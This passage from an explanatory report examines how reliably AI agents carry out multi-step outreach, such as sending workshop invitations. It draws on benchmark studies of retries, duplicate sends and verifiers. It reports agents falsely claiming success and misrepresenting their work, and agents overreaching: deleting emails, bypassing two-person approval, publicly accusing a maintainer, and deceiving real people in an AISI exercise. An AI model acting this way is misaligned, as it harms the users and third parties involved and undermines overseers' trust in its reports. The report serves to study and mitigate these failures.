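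The best model in the original Odysseys tests satisfied every item in 44.5% of tasks. Hardly any tasks succeeded within the first 15 steps. Success rates rose most between about 20 and 70 steps, then levelled off after about 80. Extra steps also eventually stopped helping on OSWorld 2.0.

Jang and colleagues also measured the share of a task's score an agent earned per step. The best models earned only 1.15%, so a perfect score would take about 87 steps at that rate.

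### Office work across several applications

AutomationBench, a test by the software company Zapier, simulates multi-step office tasks across different applications, according to Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026). It therefore resembles outreach more closely than a single-site test does.

Scores on AutomationBench have climbed quickly. Claude Fable 5 held the record at 17.4%, according to the post *Claude Fable 5 is the new top score on AutomationBench*. Fable 5.1 reached 31.4% at the start of September, and OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra later that month. By 9 November, Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9% (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*).

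Vonk points out that Anthropic produced the November figures itself, including the one for Google's model. A company has little reason to exaggerate a rival's winning score, so this result is more believable than most comparisons in launch announcements. The models still left nearly half of the tasks unfinished or got them wrong. The scores don't show how many of these failures an organiser could fix in seconds and how many would reach someone outside the office.

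Specialised sales work may be harder. Snorkel AI lists a test of revenue operations, the record-keeping and systems work that supports a sales team. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 18.4% of the tasks on the first attempt. This work includes checking that a change in one system agrees with the others, which an organiser also needs to do before sending a reminder.

### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

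An agent that completes half of the tasks in a test could complete the same half every time or a different half each time, and actual agents fall somewhere in between. An agent that completed the same half every time would be much easier to work with, because its user could learn which tasks to hand over.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) examined repeatability on the original OSWorld, which has much shorter tasks. One agent, using GPT-5, attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so the outcome varied between runs on about 42% of tasks.

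The researchers separated three possible reasons for the inconsistency, starting with randomness. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. They switched off this randomness in three smaller models and ran every task three times. If it were the main problem, the agents should have become far more consistent.

Removing chance from the agents' choices had mixed results. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three still succeeded on some runs and failed on others, presumably because the computer did not respond identically each time. Another drawback is that an agent that always makes the same choice will repeat a bad one.

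Cosmetic changes to the computer's screen also affected reliability, even though they had no bearing on the task. Among the three stronger models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% and GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, although GPT-5's drop could have been chance. Kimi 2.5's score hardly changed, but the model was inconsistent to begin with. An agent that worked in last week's rehearsal may therefore fail after a trivial update to the networking site.

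Ambiguous instructions were a more important cause. If a task has two reasonable readings, an agent may choose different ones on different runs. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, without explaining how to do the task. In a separate test, they let the agent retry up to five times after a failure, either with no explanation or with feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong.

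| Pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with clearer instructions and a single attempt than with the original instructions and up to five retries. This is encouraging for outreach, where retries are dangerous. An organiser can specify that each specialist should get one message, by email if there is an address and otherwise through the networking site. Without that instruction, an agent might reasonably write to some people twice.

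Most users would probably see smaller gains. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote the clearer instructions with the help of the program that graded the tasks, so they knew which details mattered. The simulated user also had information from the grading. An organiser knows what the workshop needs but may not foresee which detail an agent will misread.

The third cause was variation in the agent's plan. For example, an agent might open a specialist's saved profile address on one run and search for the name on the next. Starting from the clearer instructions, the researchers gave agents a plan and refined it over two rounds. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then rose to 66.2% after the second.

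A fixed plan can therefore help, but only if it is better than what the agent would have chosen. For the workshop, the organiser could save the steps from a successful run and tell the agent to follow them. On these results, this is more promising for GPT-5 than for Claude, and newer models may benefit less.

One successful rehearsal is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs will usually pass a single rehearsal, and will pass five in a row about a third of the time.

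### How small errors add up

A small chance of error at each step lowers the success rate far more on long tasks than on a message that takes a dozen steps. An agent with an independent 99% chance of success at each step and no recovery from errors would complete 74% of tasks with 30 steps, a typical length in the original OSWorld. It would complete 4% of tasks with 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0.

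Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of those tasks, which under the same assumptions corresponds to a success rate of about 99.4% per step. This figure does not measure how often the agent clicks correctly, because the assumptions are wrong in several ways.

Agents can repair errors. If an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step but notices and fixes half of them, its chance of completing 318 steps rises from 4% to 20%. If it fixes nine in ten, the chance is 73%. Better checking can therefore make an agent look much more capable, even if it makes as many errors as before. Some errors are also harmless, such as opening the wrong menu and closing it again.

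An early error can also cause later ones. An agent that misreads the date at the start will write the wrong date in every later step, even if it types accurately. A forgotten instruction has the same effect. In these cases, success depends less on the number of steps than on whether the agent understood the task.

The repeatability study also shows that tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of all runs with the original instructions. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only 19% of tasks. The actual figure was 45.4%, because the agent nearly always succeeded at some tasks and nearly always failed at others.

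The same reasoning applies to a batch of 200 invitations. If each has a 98% chance of being right, the organiser should expect four faulty ones, and the chance that all 200 are right is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. For a 90% chance of a faultless batch, the agent could make only about one fault in every 1,900 messages. A benchmark with one or two hundred tasks is too small to establish a rate that low.

Again, this assumes that the faults are independent. If the only risk were a 2% chance of a mistake in the shared text, the expected number of faulty messages would still be four, but the chance of none would be 98%. The average error rate is the same in both cases, although the organiser would prepare for them very differently.

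Real batches probably contain a few difficult invitations among many easy ones. In a hypothetical batch of 200, 180 specialists have distinctive names and current addresses, and the agent gets 99.9% of their invitations right. The other 20 share a name with someone else or have recently moved, and the agent gets only 81% of theirs right. The expected number of faults is again about four, and the chance of a faultless batch is about 1%. But nearly all the risk comes from the 20 difficult invitations, which the organiser could identify beforehand. Checking those 20 and correcting every fault would raise the chance that the whole batch is right to about 84%.

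## False reports of success, lost messages and duplicates

An agent can fail to send a message, and it can also be wrong about whether it sent one. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | The agent reports success | The agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The message went out | The organiser waits for a reply | Someone tries again, and the specialist gets a duplicate |
| The message did not go out | The invitation is lost, and nobody knows | The organiser can try again or use another channel |

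An accurate report of failure does little harm. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false reports, counts accurate reports of both failure and success as faithful.

A false report of success, or false completion, can cause the organiser to lose a guest. Suppose the agent reports that it has invited Jonas Lind through the networking site, but the message is still in the text box, unsent. The organiser takes Lind's silence for a lack of interest and gives the place to someone else. Lind never saw the invitation, so he can't point out the mistake, and the organiser may never discover it.

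A false report of failure usually does less harm than a false report of success, but it is more visible. If the agent then resends the message, Lind receives the same supposedly personal invitation twice and may reasonably conclude that nobody is paying attention. Agents can also fail to detect that they have finished a task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. One model reached its goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of them it never reported this and mostly kept moving around. An outreach agent with the same fault might press Send again.

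### Pages that mislead agents

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) examined what agents believe when a website misbehaves. The researchers built copies of seven websites, including Gmail, Amazon and Reddit. They ran each of 519 tasks once on the normal site and once on a version with a change that a competent user could always work around, such as a temporary error or a misleading message. They graded each run by the data on the site's server, so an agent got no credit if the page displayed "Saved" but the server had saved nothing.

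Six of the agents read the page as text and three saw only screenshots. The changes lowered the text-reading agents' pass rates by 22.9 percentage points on average. People's pass rates fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt and by 5.7 when they immediately repeated the task.

The nine agents failed 3,469 runs on the altered sites, and the researchers sorted 3,037 of these failures into six types. In most of the remaining 432, the agent stopped without declaring the task finished.

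| Type of failure | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading success | 1,454 | Declared the task finished with a required change missing, and used a word such as "saved" or "sent" in its last reasoning |
| Premature finish | 433 | Did the same without using such a word |
| Retry loop | 790 | Repeated one action at least five times in a row |
| Silent overreach | 336 | Made every required change, but also changed something it should have left alone |
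| Plan collapse | 24 | Stopped within five steps without declaring the task finished |
| Invented elements | 0 | Made at least three failed actions, such as clicks on missing elements (all such runs also fitted another type) |

Yin and colleagues call the first two types belief failures. These made up 75% of classified failures among text-reading agents and 42% among screenshot-only agents. The category is slightly broader than false completion, because an agent can end a run as finished without claiming success.

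The screenshot-only agents' figure is lower because they more often got stuck, mainly in retry loops, before they could declare anything. When they did declare a task finished, they were wrong 65% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 54% to 85% for the text-reading agents.

Fabricated success caused more failures than any other change. The site returned a normal confirmation, sometimes with a green "Saved" banner, but the server stored nothing. Text-reading agents failed 70% of these runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on the copy of Amazon, received the false confirmation and reported the task finished without opening the order to check. The agents had instructions to verify that a task was complete before finishing, so an organiser can't rely on such an instruction to prevent these failures.

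Agents also misread incomplete results. In a share-trading task, the site first returned errors and then marked the orders "pending". Gemini reported that both orders "were successfully placed", although neither had gone through. An agent could make the same mistake on a networking site that shows a message in the conversation before it has finished sending.

When the researchers added near-identical products to the shop, Claude Opus 4.7 bought the wrong one and confidently described it as the right one. Similarly, an agent that had written to the wrong Jonas Lind wouldn't catch the mistake by checking whether its message was sent, because the message would appear in the conversation.

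Belief failures were especially common in email. They made up 84% of the text-reading agents' classified failures on the copy of Gmail, compared with 44% on the trading site. These are shares of failures on sites the researchers had deliberately altered, so they don't show how often agents misreport ordinary emails. Newer models have also overtaken the ones in the study.

### When the agent can't tell

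In most of these cases, the agent could have found out what happened by checking. An uncertain send, where the page freezes or the connection drops just after the agent presses Send, is harder to check. The agent sees the same thing whether the request never arrived, succeeded without the confirmation getting back, or is still on its way.

Suppose all 200 invitations go out, but 2% of the confirmations get lost. A harness that automatically retries every unconfirmed request will send four specialists a duplicate. Suppose instead that three of the 200 requests never arrive, and about four of the others lose their confirmation. These seven failures look identical to the agent. Retrying them all produces four duplicates, while retrying none loses three invitations.

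Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine recent models handle this problem. The models worked with simulated services, including email, while the test program introduced faults and kept a hidden record of every action that took effect. The six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did very well on some faults and badly on others:

| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
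|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| It succeeded, but the service returned an error | 8% |
| It was still on its way when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When a confirmation is lost, strong models usually check whether the action took effect before repeating it, which prevents a duplicate. But if the message is still on its way, the agent finds nothing and sends another, and both arrive. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets an ordinary confirmation and has no reason to check.

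Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Until a slow request arrives, an agent can't tell it from a lost one, so any agent that eventually resends after a lost request will also resend after a slow enough one.

These percentages cover only runs with a fault, and runs without faults produced no duplicates. The agents seldom noticed the duplicates. They reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain.

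Telling the agent that each action must happen exactly once helps prevent duplicates. When Li removed that sentence from the instructions, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check can resolve, mostly among weaker models. Turning off automatic retries for sending also helps. Many programs retry failed requests by default without notifying the model, and in Li's test these retries cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

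### Preventing losses and duplicates

A test message to the organiser's own address, or to a colleague on the networking site, can expose a broken Send button before the first invitation goes out. But a single test has a 98% chance of missing a fault that affects 2% of messages, and it can't catch a fault that somebody introduces later, such as the edit that caused Bullock's 500 duplicates.

The harness should write to a log before and after each send. The first entry might be "about to invite Jonas Lind", and the second "confirmed", with the message's identifier. If the program crashes, the log shows where to resume. Lind has no entry if the agent never tried to write to him, both entries if the send succeeded, and only the first if the result is uncertain. If the harness logged only confirmations, an invitation sent just before the crash would look the same as one the agent never attempted.

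The log can't resolve the uncertain cases. It can also preserve an error if the model writes "confirmed" because the page looked right. The harness should write that entry itself, and only after the service returns a confirmation or the message appears in a fresh copy of the conversation.

Before resending a message that may have gone through, the agent should check the Sent folder or reload the conversation. If the message isn't there, the agent still can't be sure that the send failed, partly because search results can be out of date. In Li's simulated mail service, a search of the Sent folder ran two minutes behind. Agents often allowed for such delays but measured them from the error, not from when the original request would take effect, which they didn't know. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request produced a duplicate.

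Waiting longer before checking works better. When late requests always took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes, plus any known search delay, got everything right in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour got everything right in only 84%. An hour is a long time for a payment, but an invitation can usually wait a day. The agent could set uncertain invitations aside, finish the others, check again the next morning and then ask the organiser about any still missing.

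Asking a person is often better than using an unreliable check. In Li's test, agents produced fewer duplicates when they couldn't check an action (13%) than when they could (about 30%). Without a check, the stronger models usually asked a person, who in this simulation always knew the answer.

### Idempotent sends

An idempotent send prevents duplicates even when the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. The harness attaches a unique key to the request, and the service stores it. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without sending another message. The harness can therefore retry with that key until it gets a confirmation.

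When Li changed the simulated services to accept a key for every action that could create a duplicate, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

Letting the harness manage the keys is therefore safer than leaving them to the model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and asked what they would do after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, reused the key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed an invalid "candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials. In 11 it retried with the invalid key, which could have created a duplicate, and in the other 19 it didn't retry. The larger Sol and Terra models made no such mistakes.

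*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and the approximate time. If an outreach harness recalculated this key after the model had reworded an invitation, the key would change and the specialist could receive a duplicate. A key made from the event, the specialist and the words "first invitation" would stay the same.

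A key can't stop the agent from writing to the wrong person, or to Anna Berg at both her work and private addresses if the harness treats these as two people. Services may also delete keys after a while. In the RetryBench scenario, services kept keys for 24 hours, so a retry the next morning could come after the key had expired.

Most websites don't give browser agents this protection. The key has to be part of the request, which the page's own code writes when someone clicks Send. The agent controls only the click, and the site normally treats a second click as a new message. Some sites ignore rapid double clicks, but an agent can't count on this after reloading the page and retyping the invitation. A messaging site also can't simply reject repeated text, because people sometimes send the same words twice.

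Mail tools may not accept keys either. Li modelled the simulated services on common real ones. Only two of the 11 kinds of action that could create duplicates accepted a key, and sending email wasn't one of them.

### How honestly agents describe their work

*DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, found that the agents confuse issuing an action, seeing a screen that looks right, and producing the result, even though each can happen without the next.

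Several studies suggest that agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those, or 36%. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action must have worked rather than check whether it had. Because the agents succeeded in most conversations, they falsely claimed success in about 6% of all conversations.

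The share was only 3% of failures in telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Only one group of tasks allowed such a check, so something else about that group may explain the difference. Still, the organiser could easily add a few colleagues to the guest list and ask them whether the invitation arrived.

Users also complain about this problem, though their complaints don't show how often it occurs. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of the failures that users reported involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. Another 3.1% involved an agent misrepresenting its tools or abilities, including one that gave a false account of whether it could send email. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it collected overstated success. One agent reported "Done" after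 putting its work in the wrong place. An outreach agent might similarly report success after replying in the wrong conversation.

Newer models appear to be more honest. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's blog, quotes figures from Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with a model. Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the agents in Yin and colleagues' study, so a newer model might well produce fewer belief failures there. But Anthropic found its later Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often lied when instructed to.

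OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination test (lower is better), down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers misleading claims about the model's capabilities, so it is only indirect evidence of how often the model falsely reports finishing a task. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

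The wording of a status report can also mislead. In one experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of "completed" rose from 6.2% to 64.4% after changes that included making someone else responsible for the remaining work. The models may have meant only that they had nothing left to do. If an agent fills in 60 messages and leaves the organiser to click Send, it should report "60 drafts waiting for you", because "completed" could lead the organiser to think the messages had been sent.

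### Using a second model to check

A developer can have a separate model, called a verifier, judge whether the agent succeeded. In *VeriCUA* (2026), an ordinary verifier wrongly passed 15.4% of failed runs on a set of phone tasks and 27.9% on OSWorld's desktop tasks. The paper's own verifier, which inspects the application before deciding what to check, wrongly passed 7.7% on the phone tasks, but it reached a decision in only 82% of cases.

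The judge in *CUA-Universe* (2026) did much better. Of the 480 runs it accepted, people rated 475 fully successful and five partly successful. Of 480 runs it rejected, 25 had succeeded.

Verifiers that only read a record of the agent's work are much less dependable. Advani tested how well five models could separate false claims of success from true ones. If the developer could review only the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the best model would catch 13% of the false claims. A simple program that looked for telltale word patterns would catch 72%, although half of its warnings would be false alarms. The models tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success, but false claims contain such messages. They were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better.

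Human judgements aren't a perfect standard either. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that other people had marked as successful and disagreed about eight. One disagreement was about whether a picture showed a desktop or a mobile screen. It is much clearer whether a message reached the server, so a verifier for outreach should look up the message itself instead of judging the agent's account of sending it.

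A verifier can cause duplicates if the harness automatically resends every message the verifier flags. Suppose ten of the 200 invitations fail without anyone noticing. A verifier with the error rates of the ordinary verifier on OSWorld would catch about seven of the ten, but it would also wrongly flag about 48 of the 190 that went out. Those 48 specialists would each get a second invitation, 12 times as many duplicates as in the example with lost confirmations. The harness should instead pass the flagged messages to the organiser or look for each one in the Sent folder.

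## Messages and actions the user did not authorise

An agent overreaches when it takes an action beyond what the user authorised, whether or not the action does harm. For example, it can send a message correctly and report it truthfully even though the user never wanted it sent. Comparing what the user asked for, what the user would have accepted, and what the agent's permissions allowed helps to decide whether an action is overreach.

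### Where the line falls

Suppose Anna Berg hasn't answered her invitation or the reminder. The agent finds the address of her head of department and writes to ask whether the institute could encourage her to reply.

The organiser asked the agent to invite Berg and did not mention her employer. The agent's letter told Berg's boss that she was ignoring her mail, which few organisers would have agreed to. Sending it was therefore overreach, even though the agent broke no technical rule. The mail connector allowed it because permission to send email normally covers any address.

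No request lists every step, so it matters what the user would have accepted. If the invitation to Berg bounces, for example, the organiser would be glad for the agent to find her new address and resend it.

| Action | Did the organiser ask for it? | Would the organiser have accepted it? | Did the permissions allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend a bounced invitation to Berg's new address | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Authorised |
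| Write to Berg's head of department | Not mentioned | Almost certainly not | Yes | Overreach |
| Send a third message after the organiser set a limit of two | Ruled out | No | Yes | Overreach |
| Post the invitation through a colleague's saved login | Not mentioned | No | No, but the login works | Overreach |
| Promise to pay Berg's train fare | Not mentioned | Unclear | Yes | The agent should ask first |

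Whether an action was authorised depends on what the user would have accepted beforehand, not on how it turned out. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but also deletes several emails. They are all promotions, so Emily loses nothing, but she had asked only for advice. Similarly, if Berg's boss persuades her to attend, the organiser may be pleased, but the agent still risked the organiser's reputation without permission.

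An invitation to the wrong Anna Berg, though also literally unauthorised, is better treated as an error, because the agent was carrying out the organiser's request and a correct address would have fixed the problem. The letter to her employer is different because it went to the recipient the agent intended.

### A test built from real cases

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of overreach from sources such as online forums, news reports and research papers. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions went beyond the instruction. They turned each case into a simulated task, then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

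The agent could always finish the task without overreaching, but no technical restriction prevented it from overreaching. A simulated user answered questions and refused forbidden actions if the agent proposed them, but didn't volunteer any limits.

Each task included one of 14 kinds of pressure. Several could easily arise in the workshop:

| Pressure | How it might arise in the workshop |
|---|---|
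| Vague scope | "Fill the workshop" doesn't say how far the agent may go |
| A phrase with two meanings | "Chase everyone who isn't coming yet" could include people who declined |
| An expired instruction | Last year the organiser asked the agent to copy in a colleague who has since left |
| Goals that conflict | The organiser wants every place filled by Friday and no more than one reminder |
| A tempting item nearby | An unanswered email from a sponsor sits among the specialists' replies |
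| A slow but permitted route | The institute requires a form for group announcements, but the agent could simply email the group |
| Persuasion by someone without authority | A specialist's assistant insists that nobody would mind seeing the guest list |

The researchers ran four models at two reasoning settings in three harnesses, which gave 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 1,315 of them, or 19.2%.

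| Model | Runs with overreach | Runs that completed the task | Runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 95.7% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 95.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 83.1% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 94.8% | 30.0% |

For some models, the rate of overreach depended on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third. Across combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting, the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

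Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them. All 286 test tasks contained a pressure chosen for its potential to cause overreach, and in 118 of them it was a malicious message from an outsider. Most ordinary tasks are probably less demanding. However, the test counted only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it would miss unforeseen overreach.

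Agents in the test overreached in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate, so completing a task was no sign that the agent had stayed within its limits. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce overreach. At the higher setting, the rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under an ordinary pressure, such as a sponsor's unanswered email (23.5% of runs), than when an outsider tried to manipulate them (17.6%). One possible reason is that developers train models to resist manipulation, and an unanswered email doesn't look like a threat.

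Agents also overreached about as often when it would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%). Tasks without direct harm accounted for over a third of all overreach. A safety test that measures only damage would miss these cases, including Emily's deleted promotions.

To test the agents' consistency, the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, reasoning setting and harness. An agent overreached at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three. If each run had an independent 19% chance of overreach, the figure would have been about 47%. Agents therefore seem to overreach repeatedly in particular situations. This makes overreach easier to find in a rehearsal, if the organiser includes awkward situations such as a colleague who plays a specialist and never replies.

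### Whether asking first helps

Zhang and colleagues did not test any way of reducing overreach, but they found less of it in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing. Agents did this in 31.8% of runs and overreached in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning setting and subject area.

This doesn't show that asking prevents overreach, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to recognise. The simulated user was also unusually dependable. It answered whenever the agent asked and, as scripted, refused every forbidden action. A real organiser might reply the next day, or say yes without reading the question properly.

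The timing of the question also matters. In 313 runs, the agent both overreached and consulted the user, but in 214 of these it consulted the user only after its first overreach. If the agent writes to Berg's head of department and then asks whether that was all right, the organiser can no longer stop the message.

### What users complain about

The test shows what agents do under pressure, but not which kinds of overreach people encounter in practice. *Babysitting AI Agents* studies this using users' complaints. Its researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, from January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to find descriptions of agents handling a task in ways the user didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

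In 7.5% of the failures, the agent did something outside the task. In another 4.2%, it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Only 1.2% were complaints about agents asking for permission unnecessarily.

Like the study's figures on false reports, these are shares of complaints, not of all tasks, and many of the posts came from coding communities. Overreach may make up more of the complaints than the two categories suggest, because a further 13.0% involved an agent ignoring an explicit instruction, and some of those instructions presumably limited what it could do.

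The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate five types of failure each, based on descriptions. Participants expected the types they considered more serious to be harder to notice. They rated failing to ask before a consequential step as both serious and hard to notice. In outreach, the organiser might learn about the letter to Berg's employer only when Berg complains.

Individual complaints can be hard to verify. In September 2026, a Reddit user alleged that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a connected Gmail account without being asked. Screenshots of the discussion spread on X, where one post got more than 8.2 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026). The outlet found no independent evidence that ChatGPT had sent the email.

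The allegation remains unverified. The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT describing what it had done, but even if they are genuine, an agent's own account is weak evidence that it sent a message. A copy in the account's Sent folder would be stronger evidence. Determining whether the agent overreached would also require the full conversation and the permissions the user had set.

### What incident records add

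Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 types. The most common type, which they call boundary violation, appeared in 261 incidents in which the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated.

This category also includes incidents unrelated to outreach, such as one in which an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The databases contain only publicly reported incidents, so the counts don't show how common each type is.

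The study compares incidents in which a person took part in each of the AI's contributions with incidents in which the agent worked mostly alone. Boundary violations appeared in about 38% of incidents in each group, and all 12 types occurred in both. The failure was often unwanted text or an unwanted image when a person was involved throughout, and more often an action that had already taken effect when the agent worked mostly alone.

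Unauthorised actions can harm people who never used the agent. In one incident, an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then couldn't restore their place.

Wang and colleagues also found 44 incidents in which permission outlasted its purpose. An organiser who connects a mailbox for the spring workshop may forget about it, and the agent could still write to the same specialists in the autumn. An agent can also inherit a person's privileges within an organisation. Amazon's coding agent Kiro was given an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned a bug to fix. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve certain changes, and it took a service offline for about 13 hours. An agent working from the organiser's account could similarly post to a staff mailing list that only senior colleagues may use.

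### Vague goals

A goal such as "fill the workshop" doesn't specify which actions the organiser has authorised, so the agent has to guess. It can guess wrong even when a request sounds narrow. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 instead of listing the options. The equivalent in outreach would be an agent that invites Jonas Lind to the workshop when the organiser only asked whether he seemed a good fit.

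Graders can also disagree about what a request authorises. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a performer asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of past shows. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human grader considered the extra details unauthorised, while the model that graded the runs treated them as helpful context. The two agreed on 97 of 100 runs overall, but this kind of disagreement is hard to eliminate because the instruction is unclear.

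The organiser can reduce the guesswork by stating limits as well as a goal. The organiser could write, "Contact only the 200 people on the list. Send each of them one invitation and at most one reminder. Ask me before you promise money or change the programme." The letter to Berg's employer would break the first rule.

The harness can enforce some of these limits by rejecting unlisted addresses and counting the messages to each person. Promises of money would be harder to catch, because a promise is just another sentence in an email. Strict limits also delay some legitimate messages. If the harness accepts only listed addresses, the agent can't resend Berg's bounced invitation to her new address without asking.

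### Persistence when blocked

An agent that gives up at the first error isn't much use, so developers want agents to look for another way. The same habit can lead an agent to overreach when the obstacle is a person who hasn't agreed to something. An agent trying to get an answer from Berg might treat her silence as a problem to solve and send another reminder, then try her private address, then a colleague and finally her employer. Each step is only slightly more intrusive than the one before, and none produces an error message to signal that the agent should stop.

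Wang and colleagues describe an autonomous coding agent that proposed a change to a software project. The volunteer who maintained the project rejected the change because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about the volunteer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Its task was to contribute code, which did not require attacking anyone's reputation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a more serious case in its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. It contacted some of these people and tried to deceive them into helping with its task. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

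The institute says the agents did this to try to complete the exercise. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within its intended limits, which may have encouraged the agents to look outside those limits. But an agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI hadn't explicitly forbidden such behaviour, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed the instruction.

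This is strong evidence that agents can contact strangers without authorisation, since it comes from the organisation that ran the test and had reason to be embarrassed by the result. It is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary outreach, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and the public can't obtain these versions of the models. AISI also can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

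The workshop organiser can make it acceptable for the agent to give up, for example by telling it to record "no answer" and move on if someone hasn't replied a week after the reminder. The organiser can also set a realistic target. If about 30 of the 200 specialists are likely to accept, a target of 50 gives the agent a reason to keep pestering the other 170.

### When a summary drops an instruction

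An agent can lose track of a user's clearly stated restriction partway through a job. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, known as its context window. When an agent's history approaches this limit, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary has to leave things out, and a short instruction such as "check with me before you send anything" is easily lost among hundreds of emails.

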